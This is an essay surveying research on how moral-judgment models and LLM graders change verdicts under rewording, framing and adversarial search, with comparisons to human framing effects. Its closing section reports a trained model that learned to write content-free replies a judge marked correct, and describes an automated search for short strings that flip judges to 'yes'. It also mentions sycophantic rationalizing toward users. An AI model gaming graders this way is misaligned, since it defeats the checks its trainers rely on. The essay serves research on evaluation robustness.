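Some critics objected to predicting moral verdicts from text at all, and thought the public was arguing about details. Talat, Blix and colleagues made this objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) and developed it in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They considered such a model "unsafe at any accuracy".

They first object to the data. A situation in the Norm Bank is a snippet such as "stealing money if you are bored", with no indication of who is stealing, from whom, or what happens next. People faced with moral dilemmas choose differently in virtual reality than on paper, so the missing context can matter, and nobody can list in advance which parts of it a given case requires. Some snippets are also ambiguous in their wording, such as "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which could mean that the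 cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has one.

Delphi's labels also mix moral judgments with judgments about prudence, religious rules and convention. It returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both if you are pregnant and if you are Mormon. Fraser and colleagues tried 16 breaches of convention that people rate as odd but harmless, and Delphi classed 11 as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

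This criticism helps explain why the tricks work. When a model sees only a bare action and a short added clause, the clause has to supply nearly all the information about whether the act is justified, so training teaches the model to weight it heavily. A reader who knew the circumstances could check whether driving after a few beers really hurts no one, but the only information Delphi receives is the driver's claim.

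The second objection is about what the answers mean. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive, a summary of what certain people think. Talat and colleagues reply that "you shouldn't" is a prescription, whatever its source, and that a system built to issue such answers can't avoid reinforcing norms. They add that the two purposes make conflicting demands on the data, since a survey of opinion should include disagreement but a guide to conduct that includes it is inconsistent. Averaging doesn't solve the problem. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can come very close to the truth because the ox has a weight, but the average opinion about an unpopular minority may be a prejudice. Talat and colleagues' example is hostility to Roma people, which is a majority view in some parts of Europe.

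Jiang and colleagues accept some of this criticism. Their method comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's verdicts on many cases. Rawls later argued that general principles must also correct those verdicts, since a whole crowd can share a bias, and Jiang and colleagues agree that Delphi lacks this second step. They also say that it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. But they defend learning from examples, arguing that researchers who write the rules themselves have to put more of their own values into the system. They answer the charge that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless by citing work in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds large areas of agreement between societies, and they suggest that a machine could at least learn those.

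The reply is reasonable on the question of moral disagreement. People agree enough about morality for a model to learn something worth knowing, and a model can describe opinion without endorsing it, even if some users will take its answers as advice. But Delphi's most famous failure was on genocide, and few moral questions command wider agreement than whether genocide is wrong. That failure had nothing to do with averaging divided opinions, and a more diverse group of annotators wouldn't have prevented it unless someone had also thought to ask them whether genocide is acceptable if it makes everybody happy.

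## Controlled rewording experiments on moral judgments

To measure how often a change of wording changes a verdict, researchers write the edits in advance, apply them to every case in a collection, and count the verdicts that flip. The answers that Delphi's users shared can't show how often this happens.

Earlier tests of classifiers came close to this. Hendrycks and colleagues added a harder test set to their ETHICS dataset using adversarial filtering, which selects examples that trained models tend to get wrong. On commonsense morality, RoBERTa-large, one of the better classifiers of the time, scored about 90% on the ordinary test set and about 63% on the hard one, where guessing would score 50%. Some of that drop was inevitable because models' mistakes helped determine which examples were included.

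Contrast sets are test items that someone has edited slightly so that the right answer changes. Classifiers trained on Moral Stories (Emelin et al., 2021), a collection of short narratives in which a character keeps or breaks a norm, were less accurate on the edited items than on the originals. A model fails on a contrast set when it keeps a verdict it should change, which is the opposite of a verdict flip. Both failures matter, because a model that judged every action wrong would never flip its verdict but would be useless.

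### Eleven edits to every quarrel

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the fullest count of flipped judgments, using the 2,939 Reddit dilemmas that supplied the earlier examples of paraphrase and irrelevant detail. They had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, which deleted a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Six added a line of persuasion, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" or an admission that the narrator had behaved like this before. The other two, which the researchers call point-of-view edits, removed all traces of the forum. One kept the first person, and the other retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person".

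Four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the same model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post.

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion | Point of view | Three reruns not identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
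| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The researchers conclude that the models treat narrative perspective as morally informative, but their results suggest that perspective accounts for the smaller part of the verdict changes. The posts were already in the first person, so the first-person edit did not change the viewpoint. It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person edit.

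The instructions changed too. The models judged the original posts using the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole", and the rewritten ones using labels such as "At_Fault". The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of retelling the story and changing the labels. Reddit users have applied the forum's labels for years, and a model trained on their posts could well apply "Not the Asshole" more freely than "Not_At_Fault". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't run an experiment that changed the story but kept the labels, which would separate the two effects.

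### What a rerun would have changed anyway

A flip rate means little without the noise floor, which is how often the verdict changes when the same text is resubmitted. Suppose a model clears the narrator of a dilemma 95% of the time and blames him 5% of the time. If it clears him at first, adding a sentence about the weather and asking again will flip the verdict about one time in twenty, even if the sentence has no effect. Across 3,000 such dilemmas, that would produce about 150 flips that could be mistaken for effects of the added sentence.

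Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard as largely noise because the noise floor ran from 4% to 13%. But a floor based on three runs is too high for this comparison. For the model in the example, three runs fail to agree about 14% of the time, while a single new run differs from the majority only about 6% of the time.

The size of the correction is easy to work out when only two verdicts are in play. If the rarer one has probability q, then:

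P(three runs disagree) = 3q(1 − q)

P(a new run departs from the majority) = q(1 − q) × (1 + 4q(1 − q))

Dividing the second by the first gives one-third when q is tiny and two-thirds when q is one-half. The right floor to compare with a flip rate is therefore between one-third and two-thirds of the published floor, which is 1.3–2.6% for GPT-4.1, 2.1–4.1% for Claude, 3.3–6.5% for Qwen and 4.5–8.9% for DeepSeek. The surface edits flipped more verdicts than this in every model except DeepSeek. So surface edits seem to change some verdicts, but only a few in every hundred.

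Random flips should go in both directions and cancel out, and the flips that followed surface edits roughly did. The persuasive lines had more consistent effects. When the narrator reported that other people disapproved, verdicts shifted toward blaming him by 4.3 percentage points. A line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also increased blame, by 1.9 points, although the researchers had written it to reduce it.

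### Why flips gather in close calls

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the dilemmas 15 times each through every model to find out which were unstable before any edits. They scored the spread of verdicts from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly divided among the five options). Verdicts on dilemmas with a wider spread were more likely to flip after an edit. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. The researchers' statistical model predicted flips in 15–25% of cases with a spread of 0.05 and in 35–55% of cases with a spread of 0.4.

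Suppose a model blames the narrator whenever the case against him scores more than 50 out of 100, and an edit adds 10 points. The edit flips the verdict on a case that scored 45, which now scores 55, but not on a case that scored 5, which now scores 15. The flip rate therefore depends on how many cases lie near the threshold as well as on how much the edit changes the score. Almost any model will look fragile when tested on close dilemmas, and a model tested on obvious wrongs can look stable even if it is very sensitive to wording.

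Flips after the surface edits were concentrated in some of the dilemmas. Each dilemma received twelve verdicts after these edits, one from each of four models for each of three edits. If verdicts had flipped at random at a rate of 7.5%, about 39% of the dilemmas would have had no flips, but 59% had none.

One of the fragile cases concerns a man whose girlfriend gets very anxious after drinking caffeine. She asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When his account ended with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, instead of his original question, three of the four blamed him. Sensible people could reach either verdict, and some might think his new confidence counts slightly against him, so it would be a stretch to say the rewording fooled the models.

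Across the collection, verdicts that nobody or everybody was at fault flipped more than half the time, compared with 29.8% of verdicts against the narrator and 8.9% of verdicts against the other party. The ranking is plausible, but the sizes are doubtful. Even though more than half of the original verdicts were of the most stable kind, those against the other party, these rates would imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%. The paper reports 12.4% for all eleven edits together.

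Flips in close calls can still have consequences. Of all the flips that followed edits to the posts, 58% changed whether the narrator was blamed. The share was 78% for Qwen and 28% for GPT-4.1, which mostly moved between neighboring verdicts such as "the narrator is at fault" and "everyone is at fault".

### Changing the question instead of the case

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the way they asked for a verdict, using 1,200 original and edited posts. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict first and then explained it. In one alternative it explained first. In another, the instructions moved to the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to set up a model's behavior. Verdicts from these structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. On the unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%.

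The researchers conclude that the format of the question matters more than edits to the story. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they selected the 1,200 posts for the format test so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. The format test therefore contained many more close calls, where verdicts change more often even when the same prompt is rerun. Moving the instructions to the system prompt also changed them slightly, since that version defines the labels more briefly.

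Even so, some of the effect is probably real. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when asked the same question repeatedly, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions were moved, compared with 11% for Claude.

In another format, the model received the post with no instructions. It usually offered sympathy and practical advice, and blamed the narrator in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% in the standard format. The paper's flip rate of 55% for this format is hard to interpret because another language model had to sort the free-form advice into the five verdicts, and its choices matched those of two human raters on only 48% and 56% of a small sample. It agreed with the raters much more often on whether the advice blamed the narrator at all, so the drop in blame is more credible.

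Delphi took questions in one fixed format, so this kind of instability hardly arose. It arises when a general-purpose model is used as a judge. Anyone who builds such a model into a product has to choose a format, and that choice will determine the verdict in some close cases.

Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference to the consistency of their verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 67.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's figure rose from 58.6% to 61.3%.

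Training can make a model less sensitive to one kind of rewording while barely changing its sensitivity to another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to argue about moral questions. Reversing the order of two options changed the model's choice in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6% afterwards. But on a test that presents the same conflict from both sides, the rate at which the model sided with whoever was telling the story fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%.

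### Conversations with newer models

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually exchange several messages with it. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 such conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about decisions that an AI agent might face. Each dilemma included one reason for an action and one against it. In one, a user with little money for a charity event finds cheap supplies at a dollar store, but they were made in sweatshops.

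A script supplied most of the user's messages, ending with "So what do I do?" Another language model then scored the advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its scores exactly matched those of human raters in 86% of the cases they checked.

Irrelevant remarks had almost no effect. When the simulated user praised the weather, the average score moved by less than 0.03 points in every model. A relevant new fact moved it by as much as 0.66 points. The second result helps interpret the first, because a model that didn't respond to any new information would also give the same score after a remark about the weather.

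In some conversations the user said at the start, "I think I should" or "I think I should not". On average this moved the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro toward the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale, although in single cases the shift reached 1.5 points. It had no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Tennant and colleagues think the models adjust their justifications as well as their conclusions to suit the user, which they call "moral deliberative sycophancy". They had a language model look for passages that rationalized the user's preference, and it found more when the user had stated a view. This measure is rough, because it also flagged some passages when the user hadn't stated a view.

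The order of the two reasons mattered more. Swapping them reversed the recommendation on whether to act in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Presenting the reasons in separate messages instead of together reversed it in 10% to 24% of cases. On average, the models tended to favor whichever reason came last, but this tendency was significant only when the reasons arrived in separate messages.

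The researchers ran each conversation only once, so these percentages come without a measure of how often a model's judgment would change between identical runs. They used the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, though they acknowledge that commercial models can still vary at that setting. Random variation can't explain a consistent tilt toward the later reason, but it could account for an unknown share of the individual flips.

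Order also arguably matters in a conversation. If a friend mentions the sweatshops, hears your advice, and then brings up the tight budget, you may reasonably suspect that she wants to buy the goods. Tennant and colleagues note that a user might raise a consideration late to persuade. A model that detects this is interpreting the user correctly, even if it then gives her wishes too much weight. This reasoning doesn't justify a model changing its judgment after a paraphrase.

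The evidence on how recent models handle plain paraphrases of short cases is encouraging but very thin. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on ten scenarios, each written in two ways. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten pairs, with or without extended reasoning. When the same question was run three times, the runs disagreed on between zero and seven of Madur's 100 scenarios. Ten pairs are too few to establish that a model rarely changes its verdict when a case is paraphrased. A model that did so on a quarter of all paraphrases would still have about a 6% chance of matching on all ten pairs, and about a 24% chance of matching on at least nine.

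### Clear wrongs

People could disagree about nearly all of these cases, whereas Delphi's famous failures were about genocide, eating babies and drunk driving. A comparable experiment has to start from cases with an obvious answer.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used 687 scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset in which one of two actions is clearly preferable, such as helping a hit-and-run victim rather than ignoring him. Before each scenario they placed a short, unrelated passage describing, for example, a foul smell, a pleasant picnic or getting ready for work. They then measured the probability the model assigned to each action, which removes the randomness of sampling.

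In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average. Neutral and pleasant passages lowered it too, so a good part of the drop came from adding an unrelated passage of any kind. The figure doesn't measure how often the model's answer flipped. If the probability of helping the victim falls from 95% to 65%, helping him is still the more probable answer. But a model is a poor moral judge if a bad smell in an unrelated passage can so greatly lower the probability it gives to helping a hit-and-run victim.

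Shaw and colleagues also used 500 situations from the Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi. In Qwen3-4B, another small model, unpleasant passages raised the probability of the answer "It's wrong" by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable model in the study, showed no significant change on these situations or on a set of Reddit quarrels, but unpleasant passages did make it detectably less likely to choose the right action in the clear MoralChoice scenarios.

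Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to that context. Extended reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Qwen's written reasoning suggests a possible explanation. In one case, it included speculation that the user might be in a bad mood after an earlier experience with a roommate, followed by the question of what someone in that position would likely do. This is a sensible way to predict behavior, since people do behave worse in a bad mood, but the model had been asked to choose an action, and a prediction of bad behavior is a poor guide to that.

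These results suggest that large language models handle irrelevant details better than Delphi did. Adding "without apologizing" made Delphi condemn making pancakes, whereas comparable edits in the Reddit study changed only a few percent of verdicts, mostly in close calls. The small models in Shaw and colleagues' study seem more like Delphi. They have three or four billion parameters, compared with Delphi's 11 billion, so size may partly explain the difference. But within a single family of models, the larger version was sometimes more sensitive.

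Weak excuses also seem to work less well than they did. Delphi accepted a driver's claim that his drinking hurt no one, while the models in the Reddit study became slightly more likely to blame a narrator who insisted on his innocence. The difference in input length weakens this comparison. An added clause was much of Delphi's input, but one more sentence adds little to the Reddit posts, which were at least 1,000 characters long. Shaw and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the largest shift was more than 20 points on the very short Norm Bank situations and about 7 on the Reddit posts.

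None of these experiments adds a feeble excuse to a grave wrong, or describes the wrong in flattering words, and then counts how often a recent model judges the act acceptable. So they can't establish whether prompts like Delphi's genocide question still fool recent models. Such an experiment would be easy to run. It would need thousands of atrocities and excuses, but the right answers would be obvious and nobody would have to argue about the noise floor.

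Such an experiment would also be a useful check on attempts to fix these models. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, adding four carefully chosen examples to the untrained model's prompt reduced its sensitivity to the order of options on hard questions to 2.1% and made it side with the narrator less often. But the model then labeled 32 of 587 clear scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5.

### What edits chosen in advance can miss

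Flip rates for edits chosen in advance are evidence about ordinary inputs (claim B), not about the worst wording that someone could find.

Suppose each new wording of a clear case has a 1% chance of reversing the model's verdict. A researcher who tries one rewording will almost always find the verdict unchanged, but one who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one reversal, if the chances are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since reversals are concentrated in certain cases, and some verdicts may stay the same under any number of paraphrases. Eleven edits are too few to identify those verdicts. If one in five possible edits would reverse a verdict, there is still about a 9% chance that none of the eleven would.

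Tennant and colleagues came closest to testing models against an opponent who adapts. For each dilemma, they had a language model read the advice so far and invent a new fact that pushed the other way. In the resort dilemma, the simulated user wanted to know whether to expose the management's abuses. When the user said that armed guards were searching departing guests, Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that each new message had added another reason to do nothing. It advised the user to stay safe and report the abuses from home. But the invented facts were relevant, so a model that changed its advice wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The experiment also added only one invented fact per conversation, whereas a real search would try many irrelevant additions and keep the ones that moved the verdict furthest.

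## How often people's own moral verdicts change with wording

People also change their moral verdicts when the wording of a case changes. If a model that predicts those verdicts changes its prediction between two wordings, we need to know how people respond to both wordings to decide whether the change counts against the model.

In a classic 1981 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The two descriptions are equivalent, but 72% of the first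 group chose the first program, compared with 22% of the second group.

### How large the effects are

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants in all. When different groups read the two versions, their answers differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). That figure is probably too high, because small studies with weak effects seem to be missing from the published record. Adding estimates of the missing results reduced the difference to 0.22. Before that correction, the average effect was 0.55 for the disease problem and 0.46 for all the other scenarios together, so the effect isn't limited to the disease problem.

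We can convert these figures into verdicts by assuming that people's inclination to condemn an act follows a bell curve and that those above some threshold condemn it. On an evenly balanced case, an effect of 0.50 would move the share who condemn the act from about 40% to 60%, and an effect of 0.22 would move it from 46% to 54%. On a case that 99% condemn, an effect of 0.50 would still leave 96.6% condemning it, and an effect of 0.22 would leave 98.2%.

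Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tried to estimate directly how often framing changes moral judgments. In one experiment she surveyed, participants read about a man who lies about a defect to sell his car. Of those who first read about him selling to a stranger, 88% judged it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton takes the difference of 22 percentage points as the chance that the order determined a given person's judgment. Averaging over many such results, she concludes that about 80% of judgments would stay the same if the framing changed.

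McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups isn't the chance that a randomly chosen person would change her mind, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a share x of people make a judgment under one frame and a share y under the other, then:

|x − y| ≤ share who would change ≤ the smaller of x + y and 2 − x − y

For the car, the share of people whose verdict changes with the wording is between 22% and 46%, and Demaree-Cotton's method gives the lowest possible value, 22%. But her average covers only the thirty statistically significant results, and leaving out a dozen nonsignificant comparisons raises the estimate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects without showing both versions to the same people. Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald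 and colleagues collected did so.

The flip rates for language models count every change, so they aren't directly comparable with the 20%. The net shift is a closer comparison. In the Reddit study, it was 4.3 percentage points toward blame when the narrator reported that others disapproved. This smaller shift doesn't prove that the models are steadier than people, because psychologists usually chose hard dilemmas for these experiments and many of the Reddit quarrels were easier.

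Philosophers' moral verdicts can also change with the order in which they read scenarios. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios in different orders to philosophers, other academics and non-academics. One question was whether killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. In the results that Demaree-Cotton tabulates, 62% of philosophers agreed that it is if they had read the side-effect scenarios first, and 46% agreed if they had read the others first. Academics in other fields showed no significant order effect on this question. This may be because philosophers are more inclined to fit a principle to the verdicts they have just given. Philosophers with doctorates in ethics showed order effects too. On one dilemma, 38% of them judged a harmful act morally equal to the corresponding omission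 in one order, and 17% did in the other.

Changing who acts in a story can have even larger effects. In a 2013 experiment covered in the same survey, 53% of people without philosophical training said that "Jim" was morally obligated to shoot one captive to save the others, but only 19% said so when the story was about "you". Philosophers shifted the other way, from 9% to 36%. Demaree-Cotton thinks the change of actor may be morally relevant, since people know more about their own character and abilities than about Jim's.

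People's moral verdicts also vary when the wording stays the same. In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), participants rated the same dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Each dilemma asked whether someone should sacrifice one person to save others. About 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% changed enough that a participant made a judgment on one occasion and not on the other. The study examined three possible explanations and found no evidence for any of them. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability for the items on two questionnaires about morality, so dilemmas may not be unusual in this respect. He also found that new reasons did not easily explain people's changes of mind.

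These random changes largely cancel out in comparisons between groups, but not in a count of how many people change their answers when they see both wordings a week apart. A verdict that stays the same may still have weakened, since framing can affect how strongly people hold an intuition as well as which intuition they have, as Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?*.

### Inherited inconsistency and added errors

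If a model's verdicts shift with wording in the same way people's do, the model has inherited a human inconsistency. This is a flaw only if the model is meant to be morally right. A verdict that almost no person would give under either wording is an error the model has added, and it is always a flaw.

A model that must give a single verdict can also exaggerate a shift it has learned correctly. Suppose 54% of people approve of an act under one wording and 46% under another. A perfect predictor of the majority will flip its verdict, even though as few as 8% of people would change theirs. A fairer test compares the share of people who give each verdict with the probability the model assigns to it.

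*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on a philosophy news site, describes a suitable close dilemma. Carl, standing on a pier, sees a shark swimming toward five people. He can divert it by making loud noises, but a fisherman is swimming in its new path. Some participants answer a question about people saved, and others answer one about people killed. A model that approved under the first wording and disapproved under the second might be copying a human framing effect. Only a survey of people's answers to both versions could show whether it was.

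That defense does not work for the genocide query. On the bell-curve model, if 99% of people condemn an act, their inclinations would have to shift by 2.33 standard deviations before half approved, which is more than ten times McDonald and colleagues' corrected effect. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because adding an excuse is not the same as rewording a case. But Delphi's approval would match majority opinion only if most people accepted the excuse, and it is very hard to believe that they would.

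In a 2025 study that gave people and language models the same dilemmas, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported one bias that the models shared with people and another that they did not. People often show omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting. The models had inherited this bias and showed it more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no" regardless of what the question asked, which people did not. A model with this second bias could answer "no" to both "Should Carl divert the shark?" and "Should Carl leave the shark alone?" Those answers contradict each other, and no human framing effect accounts for the contradiction.

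### Adversarial inputs for people

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that human values probably have adversarial inputs too. Machine learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human judgment to differ. He thinks the mind is partly a collection of modules that resemble these systems and that nobody designed with much foresight, and he expects it to judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations.

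An AI that sincerely tried to help could take people outside that region by accident. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them something like a far more addictive video game. Its search for what people most want would in effect be a search for things that human judgment overrates. It might also produce wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. Other AIs might take people outside the region on purpose, and Dai thinks that attack would be easier than defense. An attacker can check whether someone has accepted a new value, but it is unclear how a defender could distinguish manipulation from useful information.

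A commenter asked how a value system could be mistaken about itself. An image classifier that labels a cat as a dog is wrong because the picture shows a cat, but a person's values seem to be the only standard for what that person values. The commenter also thought that someone faced with two completely alien situations would be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random.

Dai admitted that he didn't know how to think about this formally, but replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood or can justify philosophically seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain. He thinks random verdicts about very strange situations are more like the second kind. He also suggested that people judge their mental models of the world, so their judgments can be wrong when those models are wrong. For instance, an ineffective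 charity may appeal to donors by fooling whatever part of the mind estimates how much a donation helps. This reply is more convincing, because many donors who learned the facts would admit that they had made a mistake by their own standards. It doesn't apply to cases in which the person understands everything and approves anyway.

Framing effects can reveal moral verdicts that are wrong by a person's own standards. If a woman approves of diverting the shark under one wording and disapproves under another, but agrees that the wording is irrelevant, at least one of her verdicts must be wrong. We could find out which by asking for her considered judgment, the verdict she reaches after comparing the two versions and thinking about them.

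*Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested how much reconsideration reduces inconsistency. In its largest experiment, 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and then rated them again. In the first round, they gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time, although the average gap was only about one point. When participants reconsidered the cases on separate screens, the sum of the five gaps fell from 5.11 points to 3.68. When they saw each pair on one screen, it fell from 5.10 to 2.98. Also asking them to assess their own consistency brought no statistically significant further improvement. Across the whole experiment, 30% of the original inconsistencies stayed the same.

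Considered judgment seems to be a better standard than a first reaction, but people's verdicts often still change with wording after they reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in 2015 that philosophers' biased judgments persisted despite reflection. How much reflection reduces the inconsistency depends on how people get to reconsider. Reflection can also make their judgments worse, since a person can make two verdicts agree by abandoning the better one.

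One participant in another discussion of Dai's ideas went further and called reflection unsafe, because if someone's grand theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, the gut feeling that this is wrong protects everyone else. The example resembles the question Delphi got wrong. A defender of considered judgment can answer that people should consider the gut feeling too, but they may still give it too little weight.

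If Dai is right, a value model that matched people perfectly would still have adversarial inputs, namely the ones people themselves misjudge. The framing experiments give this some support, but they don't show how bad the worst human errors are, because the researchers chose the wordings in advance.

### Whether deliberation protects people

Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that people are much harder to manipulate than language models because they can deliberate. He says many attacks on chatbots set one norm against another, such as being helpful against avoiding harm, and the chatbot follows whichever norm the prompt makes more prominent. A person can treat both norms as provisional and weigh them in the circumstances before deciding what to do. If a caller who claims to be a colleague urgently demands access to confidential files, a careful employee may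 consider what would happen if she refused and whether she could help in a safer way.

People don't always deliberate when they should, and con artists take advantage of that. Millière cites research that cons work better on people who are stressed or overworked, and he explains that these conditions interfere with deliberation. This supports his claim that deliberation protects people. It is much weaker support for the claim that people resist manipulation better than models, because he cites no experiment that tried the same attacks on both. He bases that comparison partly on how hard it is to imagine a person falling for the usual chatbot tricks.

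He is probably right about those tricks, but they are a biased sample. Attackers developed them by trying prompts on chatbots and keeping the ones that worked. Tricks selected by trying them on people might look quite different, so a fair comparison would need one search for tricks that work on people and another for tricks that work on chatbots. The attacks also aim to make a chatbot do something harmful, which doesn't require it to judge the harmful thing to be right. A chatbot might write a hateful speech and still call it hateful when asked to judge it.

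The order effects among philosophers count against any strong version of Millière's claim, since philosophers deliberate about ethics for a living. But the effects appeared in difficult questions about acts, omissions and side effects, on which thoughtful people disagree. Demaree-Cotton notes that outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes or the case is extreme. She expects the same of clear moral cases, though she says this needs testing. Deliberation may therefore do little to stop people from changing their verdicts on hard cases, such as the shark case, and still be very good at stopping them from approving of clear wrongs such as genocide.

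## Searches for answers that reward models overrate

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose their edits in advance, whereas a search program uses each of the model's responses to choose what to try next. The clearest results of such searches concern reward models and language models that grade answers, so it is unclear how far they apply to moral verdicts.

Even fixed edits can make reward models less accurate. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to test items that pair a better answer with a worse one. The transformations, such as adding quotation marks, introducing typos and paraphrasing both answers, were designed to leave the better answer better. All ten reward models tested ranked near the top of RewardBench, the benchmark that supplied the items. In its math items, every correct answer happened to put its result in a box and every wrong answer put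 it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, which suggests that the model had partly been recognizing the format. Some of the more adversarial edits pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

High accuracy on the original items was a poor guide to robustness. Of the seven models that output a score, the most accurate lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues did not train the transformations against any particular model, and they expected targeted ones to do more damage.

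### Replies that contain no answer

Reinforcement learning can expose a grader's errors by accident. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a model to solve problems, using the language model Qwen2.5-72B to judge its answers. The judge was given the question, a reference solution and the model's answer, and marked whether the answer matched the reference. During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing short phrases that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct.

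The researchers then tried ten content-free replies on ten existing judges, using five collections of math and general questions. Some replies were phrases like these, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. Accepting any of them is an error, because a reply with no answer can't match the reference. On average, LLaMA3-70B accepted 80.6% of these replies and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The leading commercial models of the time did better, with averages of 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for GPT-o1. But Claude accepted a blank reply to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a collection of high-school math problems.

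The same judges graded ordinary answers well. On a sample of 500, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders had a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So a judge can be accurate on ordinary inputs (claim B) and still fail badly on inputs selected for their high scores (claim C), even when the selected input is blank.

Leaving the question out of the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions. This may be because a judge that sees the question works out the answer itself, finds that it matches the reference, and pays too little attention to the reply. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote of five attempts didn't reliably help. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for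 the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search for such replies. Its program uses the judge itself to generate strings of one to seven tokens that are likely to appear where the answer should be. It then substitutes each string for the answer and keeps those that change the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". The program needs the judge's output probabilities but not its internal workings. Li and colleagues looked for likely strings because a model in training could plausibly write them, whereas it would almost never write the bizarre strings that many other attacks use.

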